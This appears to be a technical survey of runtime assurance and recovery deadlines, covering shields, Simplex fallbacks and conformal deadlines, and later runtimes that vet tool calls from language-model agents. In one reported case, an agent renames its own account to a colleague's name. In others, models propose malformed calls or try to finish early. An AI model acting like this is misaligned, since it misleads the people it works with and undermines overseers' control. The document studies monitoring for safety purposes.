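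After correcting an output, the shield has to predict what the controller will do next, which is difficult because it observes the controller's outputs but not its internal state. For example, one specification for a light switch requires the light to stay on for between 1 and 5 time units. If the switch turns the light off after half a unit, the shield keeps it on for at least another half unit. The switch may have restarted its internal clock or left it running, and it may behave as though the light were on or off.

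Bloem and colleagues use fault models to determine when recovery ends. Each model contains two copies of the specification, one for behaviour before the fault and one for behaviour after it, joined by a single fault such as a wrongly reset clock. After a fault, the shield tracks all the models at once and discards any that the controller's outputs contradict. Recovery ends when the remaining models agree with one another and with the shield about the current state and clock values.

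The designer supplies a deadline $T$, and a solver for timed games searches for a shield that always reaches this agreement within $T$ of the fault. If the solver finds one, recovery takes at most $T$ whatever the controller does, provided that exactly one fault occurs and one of the models covers it. A second fault during recovery voids this guarantee, much as new faults do in Arora and Gouda's account of convergence.

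Sometimes no such shield exists. If the controller never resets one of its clocks and a fault changes that clock's value, the shield and the controller will disagree forever. The number of fault models needed to cover every fault of a given type can also grow exponentially, so the method can require a lot of computation for large specifications.

The paper's experiments use shields without the recovery guarantee, so they support the safety part of the method but don't test the deadline $T$. A controller trained by reinforcement learning drove a platoon of cars that had to stay between 5 and 200 metres apart. Without a shield, ten-car platoons crashed in 983 of what appear to be 1,000 simulations. (One caption gives 10,000, but the average time before a crash fits only the smaller number.) With a shield, no platoon of any size crashed.

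### Recovery along a contraction tube

A third deadline comes from a rate of convergence. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, start from a reference trajectory that the fallback would follow if nothing disturbed it. Around the trajectory they certify a tube, which contains every state within a distance $r$ of it. Inside the tube, the fallback must be contracting, which means that neighbouring trajectories approach each other at a rate of at least $\gamma$. If the monitor hands over inside the tube at time 0, the distance $L$ from the reference satisfies

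$$L(t) \le e^{-\gamma t} L(0).$$

Getting from distance $r$ to a smaller distance $\rho$ therefore takes at most

$$\frac{\ln(r/\rho)}{\gamma}.$$

This is the continuous-time version of the earlier bound for geometric decay. The tube also has to lie inside the safe set, so the recovery starts and ends in safe states.

As in discrete time, a persistent disturbance limits how small $\rho$ can be. If it can push the state away at a speed of up to $\bar d$, the theorem guarantees only that the distance approaches a residual of $\bar d/\gamma$ or less. For any $\rho$ above the residual, rearranging their inequality gives a deadline of

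$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{r - \bar d/\gamma}{\rho - \bar d/\gamma}.$$

With $r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.14$ per second and no disturbance, halving the distance takes at most 5 seconds. A disturbance of $\bar d = 0.05$ leaves a residual of 0.36 and raises the deadline to 10.7 seconds.

The monitor must also make sure that the learned controller doesn't leave the tube between checks. Berrueta and colleagues use the energy $E = L^2/2$, its current rate of change $\dot E$, and a bound $K$ on how fast that rate can change. The controller may keep running for another $h$ seconds if

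$$E + h\dot E + \tfrac12 K h^2 \le \tfrac12 r^2.$$

With $r = 1$, $E = 0.3$, $\dot E = 0.5$ and $K = 2$, the learned controller can run for about a quarter of a second before the monitor must check again. The calculation requires a bound on the controller's behaviour only over this interval.

A larger tube lets the learned controller run for longer, but the deadline grows with $\ln r$. The paper gives an algorithm that enlarges a tube in small steps and rechecks it after each one. In a two-dimensional example, the algorithm roughly doubled the tube's area, to 83% of the region from which some controller could keep the system safe.

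### The quadrotor and racecar tests

In 20 simulated trials, a quadrotor had to fly 12 metres past an obstacle of uncertain size. The main controller followed a fast plan based on an obstacle radius of 0.3 metres, but the obstacle actually extended between 0.66 and 0.80 metres from its centre along each axis. The fallback followed a wider path that allowed for the full 0.8 metres.

The quadrotor reached its goal in all 20 trials, in 5.2 seconds on average. It also reached the goal every time with a backup control barrier function, which blends the commands of the two controllers instead of switching between them, but took 6.7 seconds. With an ordinary control barrier function, which adjusts commands to keep the state inside a chosen safe set, it collided in all 20 trials. These collisions are weak evidence against ordinary control barrier functions, because the one tested was given the wrong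 obstacle size and had no fallback.

The trials support the safety claim better than a short recovery deadline. The quadrotor's certified convergence rate is 0.14 per second, so halving its distance from the reference can take 5 seconds, nearly the whole flight. The certificate covers 14 seconds and guarantees that the distance falls to 14% of its initial value in that time. Some gusts were also stronger than the disturbance theorem allows. The quadrotor still stayed in its tube, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this under such gusts.

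Berrueta and colleagues also tested the method on a full-size racecar in the rain, at up to 20 metres per second. The main controller followed an aggressive racing line and the fallback a conservative one. In one recovery, the onboard computer scheduled the switch 0.93 seconds before the car was due to cross the monitor's threshold.

The 30-minute run included eight recoveries. A combined measure of the car's sideways error and its rate of change was between 0.25 and 0.80 just before the switches and below 0.09 after the recoveries. These figures show how far the error fell, but certifying a deadline would also require the contraction rate of the car's fallback controller.

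Neither test used a learned policy, although the theorem allows one. The theorem covers only a single switch to the fallback. The racecar must have returned to the aggressive line between its eight recoveries, but Berrueta and colleagues leave certifying that return to future work.

### Deadlines estimated from past recoveries

A learned controller that is adapting to a change, such as a wet road, may recover by itself. Switching to the fallback controller at the first sign of trouble would interrupt that recovery, but waiting too long would waste time if the learned controller can't recover. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past measurements to bound the next one, can limit how long the system waits.

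Suppose engineers have recorded $n$ recovery times and accept a probability $\alpha$ that the next one will exceed the deadline. They sort the recorded times and use the $k$-th smallest as the deadline, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

If the next recovery comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its time is equally likely to have any rank among all $n+1$ times. It therefore meets the deadline with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. With 99 recorded recoveries and $\alpha = 0.05$, the deadline is the 95th smallest time. For a 99% guarantee, the deadline would be the longest of the 99 times, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 recordings.

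The method needs no model of the controller, but its guarantee is weaker than the three above. The 95% is an average over all recoveries, so the controller might miss the deadline on most steep hills and still meet it in 95% of recoveries overall. Adaptation can also break the main assumption, because recoveries recorded before the controller changed may be shorter or longer than those after. The deadline only bounds how long a successful recovery usually takes, so the monitor still has to check at every step that the fallback could take over.

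An engineer can combine both kinds of deadline. Suppose the fallback takes over after a conformal deadline of 12 steps and needs at most 10 more to recover from any state the monitor allows. The system then recovers within 22 steps. The statistical part affects only how often the fallback intervenes, so an error in it can't invalidate the 22-step bound.

### Why repeated handovers can block progress

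A fallback controller can meet its recovery deadline every time and still prevent the system from finishing its task. Suppose a robot has 10 units of work left. The learned controller takes a bad action that raises this to 13, and the monitor switches to the fallback. The fallback restores a safe state, lowers the remaining work to 11 and returns control to the learned controller. If this cycle keeps repeating, the remaining work grows by 1 unit each time, so the robot never finishes even though every recovery is safe and on time.

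Nigam and Talcott suggest setting the level for returning control well away from the level for taking it, which reduces this kind of oscillation. A fixed minimum time under the fallback would also slow the oscillation. Neither guarantees progress, because the system might still lose more in each learned phase than it gains in each recovery.

### Reversible Simplex and the cost of a rejected action

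*Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) solves this by making the fallback undo the damage before control returns to the learned controller. The paper considers a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal. Its learned controller is a fixed table of actions, trained by reinforcement learning. A nonnegative function $V$ on states, with maximum $V_{\max}$, measures how far the robot is from finishing.

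The monitor accepts a learned action if it lowers $V$ by at least a fixed amount $\nu$ and by enough to cover a running cost. It can check an action only from the state that follows, so a rejected action has already taken effect when the fallback takes over. The proof therefore needs a bound $\Delta$ on how much one rejected action can raise $V$.

When recovery number $j$ begins, the supervisor stores the current value of $V$ as $B_j$. The supervisor returns control to the learned controller only if $V$ has fallen to $B_j - \delta_R$ or lower, where $\delta_R$ is greater than $\Delta$. The robot must also be in a state that the certificates cover for the learned controller, and the fallback must have run for a minimum time.

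After the return, accepted actions can only lower $V$ further, and the next rejected action raises it by at most $\Delta$. The next recovery therefore starts from

$$B_{j+1} \le B_j - (\delta_R - \Delta) = B_j - \varepsilon_{\text{sw}}.$$

These starting values are never negative, so the number of recovery intervals is at most

$$1 + \left\lfloor \frac{V_{\max}}{\varepsilon_{\text{sw}}} \right\rfloor.$$

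This is a ranking function that counts handovers instead of steps. In the example above, a bad action raises $V$ by 3 and each recovery lowers it by 2. If every recovery had to lower $V$ by 5, successive recoveries would start at 13, 11, 9 and so on. With $V_{\max} = 100$, there could be at most 51 recoveries.

A larger $\delta_R$ reduces the number of recoveries but makes each one harder to complete. If the fallback can't complete a recovery, the learned controller never regains control. The robot still reaches the goal, because the conditions also require the fallback to be able to get there by itself.

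### Which parts of the total time have a number

The theorem guarantees that the robot reaches its goal in finite time, but only some parts of that time have a stated bound.

| Part of the run | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Number of recovery intervals | At most $1 + \lfloor V_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\text{sw}} \rfloor$ |
| One interval of learned control | At most $1 + \lfloor V/\nu \rfloor$ samples, with $V$ taken at its start |
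| Recovery from a covered handover | At most a computed number of samples |
| Any other recovery, including one that ends at the goal | Finite |
| Total time to the goal | Finite |

For a covered handover, the certificate contains attractor ranks for boxes of states instead of single states. The target set consists of the states in which the learned controller may resume control, and the highest rank bounds the recovery time. The conditions require only some handovers to be covered.

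The missing numbers could probably be computed from the same certificate. The fallback first turns the robot towards the goal and then drives it there, and it can't go back from driving to turning. In each phase, a Lyapunov function $W$ satisfies

$$W_{k+1} \le (1-\lambda) W_k + \ell,$$

and the phase is complete once $W$ falls to a threshold $M$ above $\ell/\lambda$. By the argument for geometric decay with a disturbance, a phase that starts from $W_0 > M$ lasts at most

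$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln\big((W_0 - \ell/\lambda)/(M - \ell/\lambda)\big)}{\ln\big(1/(1-\lambda)\big)} \right\rceil$$

samples. With $\lambda = 0.05$, $\ell/\lambda = 1$, $W_0 = 101$ and $M = 2$, this is 90 samples. Allowing 90 for each phase and one for the change between them gives 181 samples per recovery, or about 9 seconds at the robot's sampling interval of 50 milliseconds.

The total time under learned control has a tighter bound than the table suggests. Each completed recovery more than offsets any increase in $V$ from the rejected action before it, so the whole run contains at most $V_{\max}/\nu$ accepted actions. Each learned interval adds one more action at its end. With $V_{\max} = 100$, $\nu = 0.5$ and 51 recoveries, the total is at most 252 actions, or 13 seconds. The recoveries could take up to 51 times 181 samples, which is nearly eight minutes. To shorten the deadline, an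 engineer would therefore gain most from a faster fallback or fewer handovers.

These figures are illustrative. Shahna and colleagues describe how to construct the certificates but don't verify them for the systems they tested, so their robot has no certified values of $V_{\max}$ or $\varepsilon_{\text{sw}}$. The theorem also assumes exact knowledge of the state at each sample, but the robot estimates its position from cameras.

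### Tests of reversible Simplex

The simulations compared several arrangements in 20 episodes each, with the same starting states and disturbances.

| Arrangement | Episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 20 of 20 |
| Fallback alone | 20 of 20 |
| Switching both ways, with the repayment rule | 20 of 20 |
| Switching both ways, without the rule | 18 of 20 |
| Switching to the fallback for good | 0 of 20 |

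The two failures without the rule are weak evidence for it, because if the rule made no difference, two episodes whose outcomes differed with and without it would both favour it a quarter of the time. The supervisor stopped both runs when its conditions allowed no controller to continue, so neither was a crash. It also stopped all 20 runs in the last row, so Shahna and colleagues don't treat that row as evidence that returning control helps.

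The first two rows make the comparison harder to interpret. Each controller could finish the task alone in these episodes, so adding a supervisor to switch between them could worsen the results but not improve them.

The number of handovers differed more clearly. Without the repayment rule, control returned to the learned controller 796 times, about 40 times per episode. With the rule, it returned 320 times, or 16 per episode. Of the 796 returns, 742 would have broken the rule, yet 18 of the 20 episodes still reached the goal. The rule is sufficient for progress under the theorem's conditions, but it was stricter than these episodes needed.

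Shahna and colleagues also ran 24 trials on a 6,000-kilogram robot, on asphalt and soft ground. The supervisor acted every 50 milliseconds, above a faster wheel control system. It triggered eight recoveries, and in all eight the system recovered enough for the learned controller to take over again. The trials show that the supervisor can run on a real machine. Shahna and colleagues state that neither the simulations nor the trials verify the theorem's conditions.

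### Enforcing liveness on a learned policy

The repayment rule works for a single goal because the run ends when the system reaches it. A robot that has to return to its charging station repeatedly needs a different method. Most shields enforce only safety, so they would let a learned policy drive the robot safely until its battery ran out.

*Follow the STARs* (2025) extends shielding to liveness, covering the same requirements as parity games. The name stands for strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields. An ordinary winning strategy for a parity game chooses one move in each state and would constantly override the learned policy. A strategy template instead describes many winning strategies at once, using three kinds of rule:

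- The controller must never make certain moves.
- It may make certain other moves only finitely often.
- If it keeps returning to certain states, it must keep choosing from a given set of moves there.

The shield does not have to intervene as long as the policy obeys these rules. The last two are harder to enforce than the first, because they are liveness requirements and the robot can always put off recharging. STARs therefore has an adjustable parameter that controls how strongly the shield pushes the policy towards the required moves. In tests on a mobile-robot benchmark, changing this parameter controlled how much the shield interfered with learned policies, including when the requirements changed during operation.

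A liveness guarantee of this kind doesn't set a deadline, but a shield can enforce it in a way that does. Suppose the robot regularly passes the turning to its charging station and its policy takes the turning with probability 1% each time, so that it recharges once in 100 passes on average. A shield that raised the probability to 20% would reduce the average to 5 passes, but the robot could still miss the turning any number of times in a row. If the shield also forced the turn after nine consecutive misses, the robot would never wait more than ten passes. A limit in minutes would also require a bound on the time between passes.

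## Recovery guarantees for language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools such as a file system, a calendar or a payment service. The model writes a request, ordinary software executes it, and the model reads the result before writing its next request. The agent may have to recover from a failed tool call, a half-finished update or a mistake of its own.

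The earlier methods depend on knowing what the controller can do next. For a small neural controller, a verifier can work this out from the weights. A language model is far too large for that, and its next request can depend on everything in the conversation so far. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) points out that developers also replace these models every few months. A proof about one model would therefore soon be out of date.

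Recovery is also harder when an agent acts on the outside world, because some effects are irreversible and others go unnoticed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back. Nothing in the run identified the mistake, so no recovery started.

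Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of this general kind. In 31% of them, something flagged a problem but no response removed the error. Restoring the agent's own state to a point before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. A language model made these judgments from the logs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Certifying the runtime instead of the model

Researchers certify the runtime, the software that receives each proposed tool call and decides whether to execute, change, delay or retry it. As in the Simplex architecture, the proof treats the learned part as a black box and relies on the simpler software around it.

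Baheri and Wei's runtime describes the agent's situation with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files and whether an irreversible tool call has already happened. This gives a finite set of states, and logs of past runs provide estimates of how each type of call moves the agent between them. A filter lists the calls allowed in each state. It always allows HALT, which ends the task safely and hands control to a person.

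The certificate bounds the probability that any model behind the filter causes irreversible harm within $T$ calls, so a new model can replace the old one without a new proof. In tests, seven controllers, six of them built on language models, caused no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes.

The proof assumes that the listed facts contain everything in the history that affects what a call will do. If the rest of the history can shift the probabilities of the next state by a total of $\eta$, the bound rises by up to $T\eta/2$. For a task of $T = 50$ calls, an $\eta$ of 0.01 adds up to 25 percentage points.

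A filter that allows only HALT gets a perfect certificate because it reduces the risk to zero, but an agent behind it can't do anything, so a recovery guarantee also has to cover progress. *AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) certifies safety and progress separately.

### Proposal sets and information states

At each step in Zhong and Zhu's model, the language model proposes a call, the runtime chooses an intervention, a disturbance occurs, and then the runtime checks the result. The proof assumes a proposal set, which contains every call the language model might propose in a given state with a given history, but it doesn't require probabilities for these calls.

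Whether a certificate exists can depend on the agent's history. Suppose a database switches to a new format, and a write in the wrong format corrupts it. An agent that remembers the switch proposes writes in the new format, while one that started before the switch and hasn't seen it proposes writes in the old format. If the runtime can only pass proposals on, the system is safe as long as the agent's memory matches the database's current format.

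A simpler model might omit the history and still list every proposal that could occur with each database format. Both kinds of write would then be possible with both formats, so the runtime couldn't guarantee safety with either. Zhong and Zhu prove that dropping the history never enlarges the certified region and can leave it empty.

The runtime usually can't observe the full state or history. Its information state is a pair $(B, a)$, where $a$ is the current proposal and $B$ contains every combination of state and history that fits what the runtime has observed. If $S(x, a)$ is the set of interventions that would be acceptable in case $x$, the runtime needs one that belongs to all of these sets:

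$$\bigcap_{x \in B} S(x, a) \neq \emptyset.$$

After each intervention, the runtime works out every possible result and discards those that don't fit the next observation and proposal. For example, a runtime that can't see the database's format could infer it from the format of the proposed write, if the agent's memory is always correct.

Tracking these sets exactly can take a lot of computation, because $N$ combinations of state and history can form up to $2^N - 1$ sets. That is about a million for $N = 20$ and a trillion for $N = 40$. A language model's summary can replace the exact set only if it keeps every distinction that affects later proposals, observations and safe actions.

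### Staying safe and finishing the task

Zhong and Zhu compute two sets of information states. For the safety set, they start with all the information states in which every possibility is safe, then repeatedly remove any state from which no intervention keeps all outcomes inside the remaining set. The runtime can stay safe forever from any state in the final set, $\mathcal{V}_\infty$.

For progress, they start with $\mathcal{R}_0$, the states in which the runtime has verified that the task is complete. They then add states in rounds:

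$$\mathcal{R}_{n+1} = \mathcal{R}_n \cup \{q \in \mathcal{V}_\infty : \text{some safe intervention leads only to } \mathcal{R}_n\}.$$

These rounds assign attractor ranks as before, but to the runtime's information about the state instead of to the true state. From rank $n$, the runtime can complete and verify the task in at most $n$ steps.

The test system is small enough to work through by hand. A task consists of $L$ updates to a record held on two servers, A and B. Only one server is current at a time, and which one is current may change before any decision. The runtime can send an update to A, send it to B or hold. It commits a violation if it sends an update to the wrong server or applies the same update twice.

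The first attempt at an update may fail without any sign of failure, because the server returns the same acknowledgement either way. The runtime can then read the record to find out what happened. A second attempt always succeeds. For a single update with server A current, the ranks are:

| What the runtime knows | Useful intervention | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| The update is complete | none needed | 0 |
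| The first attempt failed | send to A | 1 |
| No attempt so far | send to A | 2 |

The second row joins in round 1 because the retry is certain to work. The third joins in round 2 because its first attempt may lead to the second row. With several updates, the rank is $2r - f$, where $r$ is the number of updates remaining and $f$ is 1 if the current one has already failed once and 0 otherwise. The rank falls by at least 1 with every attempt, so $L$ updates take at most $2L$ attempts.

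The bound depends on the assumption that a second attempt can't fail. If each update could fail up to $m$ times, the bound would be $(m+1)L$, and with no limit on failures there would be no bound. The bound also limits the number of attempts, not the time they take. If each attempt, including its check, took at most 30 seconds, six updates would need at most six minutes of tool time, plus the time the model takes to write its proposals.

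### What happened in the tests

Zhong and Zhu tested models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-4 families on 30 tasks with two, four or six updates each. Five repetitions gave 450 episodes with the complete runtime. In 428 of them, every proposal stayed within the assumed set, and all of these episodes finished within $2L$ attempts without a violation. The runtime verified that they had finished.

The guarantee doesn't apply to the other 22 episodes. In each, the model made a malformed call, proposed an update that didn't fit the task, repeated a completed update or tried to finish too early, so the experiment stopped the episode. The whole system therefore completed 95.1% of its tasks, although the certificate is correct for every run it covers.

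Language models usually sample each word from a distribution that gives every word some chance, so a strict proposal set would have to contain every possible call. An engineer can instead allow a small probability that a call falls outside the assumed set. If the chance that any assumption fails is at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the chance of leaving the safe states within $H$ steps is at most $H\epsilon$, and the chance of missing the $2L$ deadline is at most $2L\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and six updates ($L = 6$), the chance of missing the deadline is at most 1.2%.

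Zhong and Zhu warn against taking $\epsilon$ from the failure rate in a single experiment. In their own results, for example, either 47 or 48 of the 50 episodes stayed within the proposal set for each of the nine combinations of model family and task length. Counts from independent episodes would normally vary more, so the 95% rate may not carry over to other tasks.

The tool failures weren't independent. About 5% of first attempts failed, but at least one six-update run took the full 12 attempts, which requires all six first attempts to fail. Independent failures at that rate would produce such a run about once in 70 million runs. The simulated environment evidently concentrated its failures in a few episodes. This clustering tests the worst-case bound well, but it makes the average number of retries a poor guide to how a real tool would behave.

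### Safe but unable to continue

In another version of the test, Zhong and Zhu removed the telemetry that shows which server is current. The runtime's information state then contains two possibilities, and the acceptable interventions are

$$\{\text{send to A}, \text{hold}\} \cap \{\text{send to B}, \text{hold}\} = \{\text{hold}\}.$$

Holding is safe indefinitely, so the information state stays in $\mathcal{V}_\infty$. But the state never gets a rank, because holding doesn't complete an update. All 428 episodes stalled, with no violations and no completed tasks. If the runtime had to guess, it would choose the wrong server in one of the two cases.

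Removing other abilities also removed the progress guarantee:

| Runtime | Violations | Tasks completed | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 of 428 | 428 | $2L$ attempts |
| Can't see which server is current | 0 of 428 | 0 | None |
| Can't send to server B | 0 of 428 | 410 | None |
| Can't check whether an update worked | 0 of 428 | 410 | None |

The last two versions completed 96% of these tasks without a certificate, because the failures they couldn't handle were rare in the test. In the last version, the runtime couldn't detect which tasks it had completed, and only the experimenters could count them.

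A query that identifies the current server would restore the guarantee only if its answer stayed valid until the update arrived. In this system, the current server can change before any decision, so the answer to a query that takes its own step might already be out of date.

### Lost replies and blocked duplicates

Any agent that sends messages can get stuck in a similar way. In *LoopSkill*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a strict runtime for coding agents in which a coordinator sends work to other agents. The runtime records each message in an outbox before sending it. If the send returns an error, the message may still have arrived, so resending it could make two agents do the same work. Instead, the coordinator looks for the task the message should have created and continues only if it finds exactly one match.

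Three of the 19 scored runs stayed in this state until they exhausted their repair budget. The rule against blind resending prevented the runtime from sending the message again, but the runtime couldn't determine whether the original had arrived. In Zhong and Zhu's terms, its information state contained both "delivered" and "not delivered". Resending is acceptable only if the message didn't arrive, and moving on only if it did, so the runtime could only wait.

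None of the 19 runs completed the workflow. Apart from the three stuck runs, most failed for other reasons, such as mismatched identifiers or reports in the wrong format. Seven of the 19 still produced code that passed hidden tests, compared with 14 of 20 runs of an ordinary coding agent with the same 30-minute limit. Zhao and colleagues cut the experiment short after seeing interim results and treat it as exploratory. The three stuck runs show that blocking duplicates can prevent progress, but they don't show how often this would happen elsewhere.

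One remedy is to make the receiver ignore repeated copies of a message. The runtime can then resend a message whether or not the first copy arrived, so it has a productive action again. Wang and colleagues note that a language model may write a retry differently from the original request, so that the receiver doesn't recognise it as a duplicate. The runtime should therefore store the original request and resend it unchanged.

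Another remedy is a limit on how late a message can arrive. Suppose every copy of a message arrives within 10 seconds or is lost for good, and at most two copies can be lost. The runtime can check every 10 seconds and resend the message if no copy has arrived, which guarantees delivery within 30 seconds. Without this limit, the original message might still arrive after the runtime resends it.

### Effects that a rollback cannot undo

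Many agent systems save checkpoints so that they can return to an earlier state after a failure. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why restoring a checkpoint may not be enough for recovery. In its example, one part of an agent proposes meeting times and another sends invitations for one of them. The system then finds that the first part used an out-of-date calendar. It can restore the first part and run it again, but people already have invitations for a time that the new run may not propose.

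DART allows a local rollback only if it can identify the part that failed, has a suitable checkpoint for it, and finds that no committed later work used that part's output. The rules for outside effects must also permit the rollback. Otherwise DART reruns the whole task. Yang and colleagues describe a full rerun as safe but wasteful. It is safe only if the earlier effects can be reversed or repeated harmlessly, since a rerun might send a second set of invitations. Wang and colleagues report that agents restored from checkpoints can repeat payments for the same reason.

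A recovery certificate requires a target set that the system can still reach after the irreversible effect. For example, once an agent has sent incorrect invitations, no controller can return to a state in which nobody has received them. A designer could instead define recovery as cancelling the old invitations and sending correct ones, then bound the number of tool calls this takes. If no correction would be acceptable, as with the disclosure of a secret, the runtime has to prevent the action.

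### Retry limits, measured times and recovery laws

A retry limit bounds how long the runtime keeps trying but does not guarantee recovery. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of tool calls. For example, a shop's agent must confirm who a customer is before it looks up an order. Agent-C uses an SMT solver to check each proposed call. If the call breaks a rule, the model generates another until one complies or it reaches a limit on attempts.

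In tests, agents with Agent-C followed the rules in every task but didn't always complete it. They completed 75.2% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70.6% with GPT-5, which was better than without Agent-C. A limit on attempts guarantees that the retries end, but not that they succeed. With a limit of five, all the attempts fail about 3% of the time if each one independently has a 50% chance of complying, but they always fail if the model keeps making the same mistake.

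In Baheri and Wei's tests with language models, a HALT after the fourth refusal in a row makes the second outcome safe. This bounds the number of refusals before a safe stop, but a person still has to finish the task.

*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) reports a median recovery time of 6.21 seconds over 200 runs of a simulated agent system. The slowest tenth took at least 10.73 seconds. The fault was usually a document search that returned a low confidence score. The program then chose a response, such as retrying a tool or asking for human approval, and simulated how long it would take. The median therefore mostly reflects the delays the experimenter set.

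Or also states that the system spent about 8% of its time on recovery, but the paper's own formula for uptime gives about 48%. The system averages 6.73 seconds between faults and takes about 6.21 seconds for each recovery, so it spends about $6.21/(6.73 + 6.21)$ of its time recovering. The 8% is a lower bound on the share of time it spends working normally.

With 200 recoveries from a real system, the conformal method described earlier would give a 95% deadline equal to the 191st smallest time.

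Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose a formula that predicts how much an agent loses by recovering imperfectly. They combine the success rate $R$ and the cost $C$, measured in tokens and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, into an efficiency score. With the settings used in their experiments, the score and the predicted loss are

$$E = \frac{R}{1 + 0.5\,C}, \qquad \text{predicted loss} = 10\,(1 - E).$$

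The loss is an average over many runs, relative to the best recovery policy. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu derive the formula by assuming, among other things, that the pattern of tool failures doesn't change over time. They fit no parameters in their main tests, and they report that the formula's predictions were within 5% of the observed losses.

That agreement can't hold for every policy they tested. They measure each observed loss relative to the best policy in the test, so that policy's loss is zero by definition, but the formula predicts a positive loss for it unless its efficiency score is exactly 1.

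Even a correct formula of this kind wouldn't give a recovery time. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs at a fifth of the maximum cost scores 0.82, and so does one that succeeds in 82% of runs at almost no cost. The formula predicts the same loss for both, although the first may take much longer to recover.

### Whether undecidability rules out these guarantees

A more general objection is that agent safety is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine it correctly in every case. For any program $M$, one can build an agent that runs $M$ and then deletes a database. This agent does harm exactly when $M$ finishes. A verifier that was right about every such agent could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. The same argument applies to recovery, because an agent that runs $M$ and then repairs the database recovers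 exactly when $M$ finishes.

The argument is correct, but it applies to a verifier that has to handle arbitrary programs with unlimited memory. Zhong and Zhu's model has finitely many information states, so both of their computations must end. Their runtime also receives the proposal to delete the database, so it doesn't have to predict what $M$ will do. If it blocks all such proposals, the agent can't do this harm whether or not $M$ finishes, but the runtime will sometimes block a harmless deletion.

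A deadline also avoids the problem, even without a finite model. No algorithm can always determine whether $M$ will eventually finish, but running $M$ for a million steps shows whether it finishes within a million steps. Whether an agent recovers by a deadline can therefore be decidable even when whether it ever recovers is undecidable.

Undecidability matters again if a tool runs arbitrary code. A runtime that approves a call to run a script can't always determine what the script will do. For the same reason, no general algorithm can confirm that every tool behaves as the finite model specifies. The runtime can treat the script as if it might do anything its permissions allow, or it can run the script in isolation with a time limit and inspect the result before releasing it.

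The language model itself is a fixed network that reads a limited amount of text, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and an algorithm could in principle check its proposals for all of them. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ inputs of just ten tokens, and checking them all would take too much computation. Engineers therefore have to use the runtime to enforce the proposal set or estimate how often the model leaves it.
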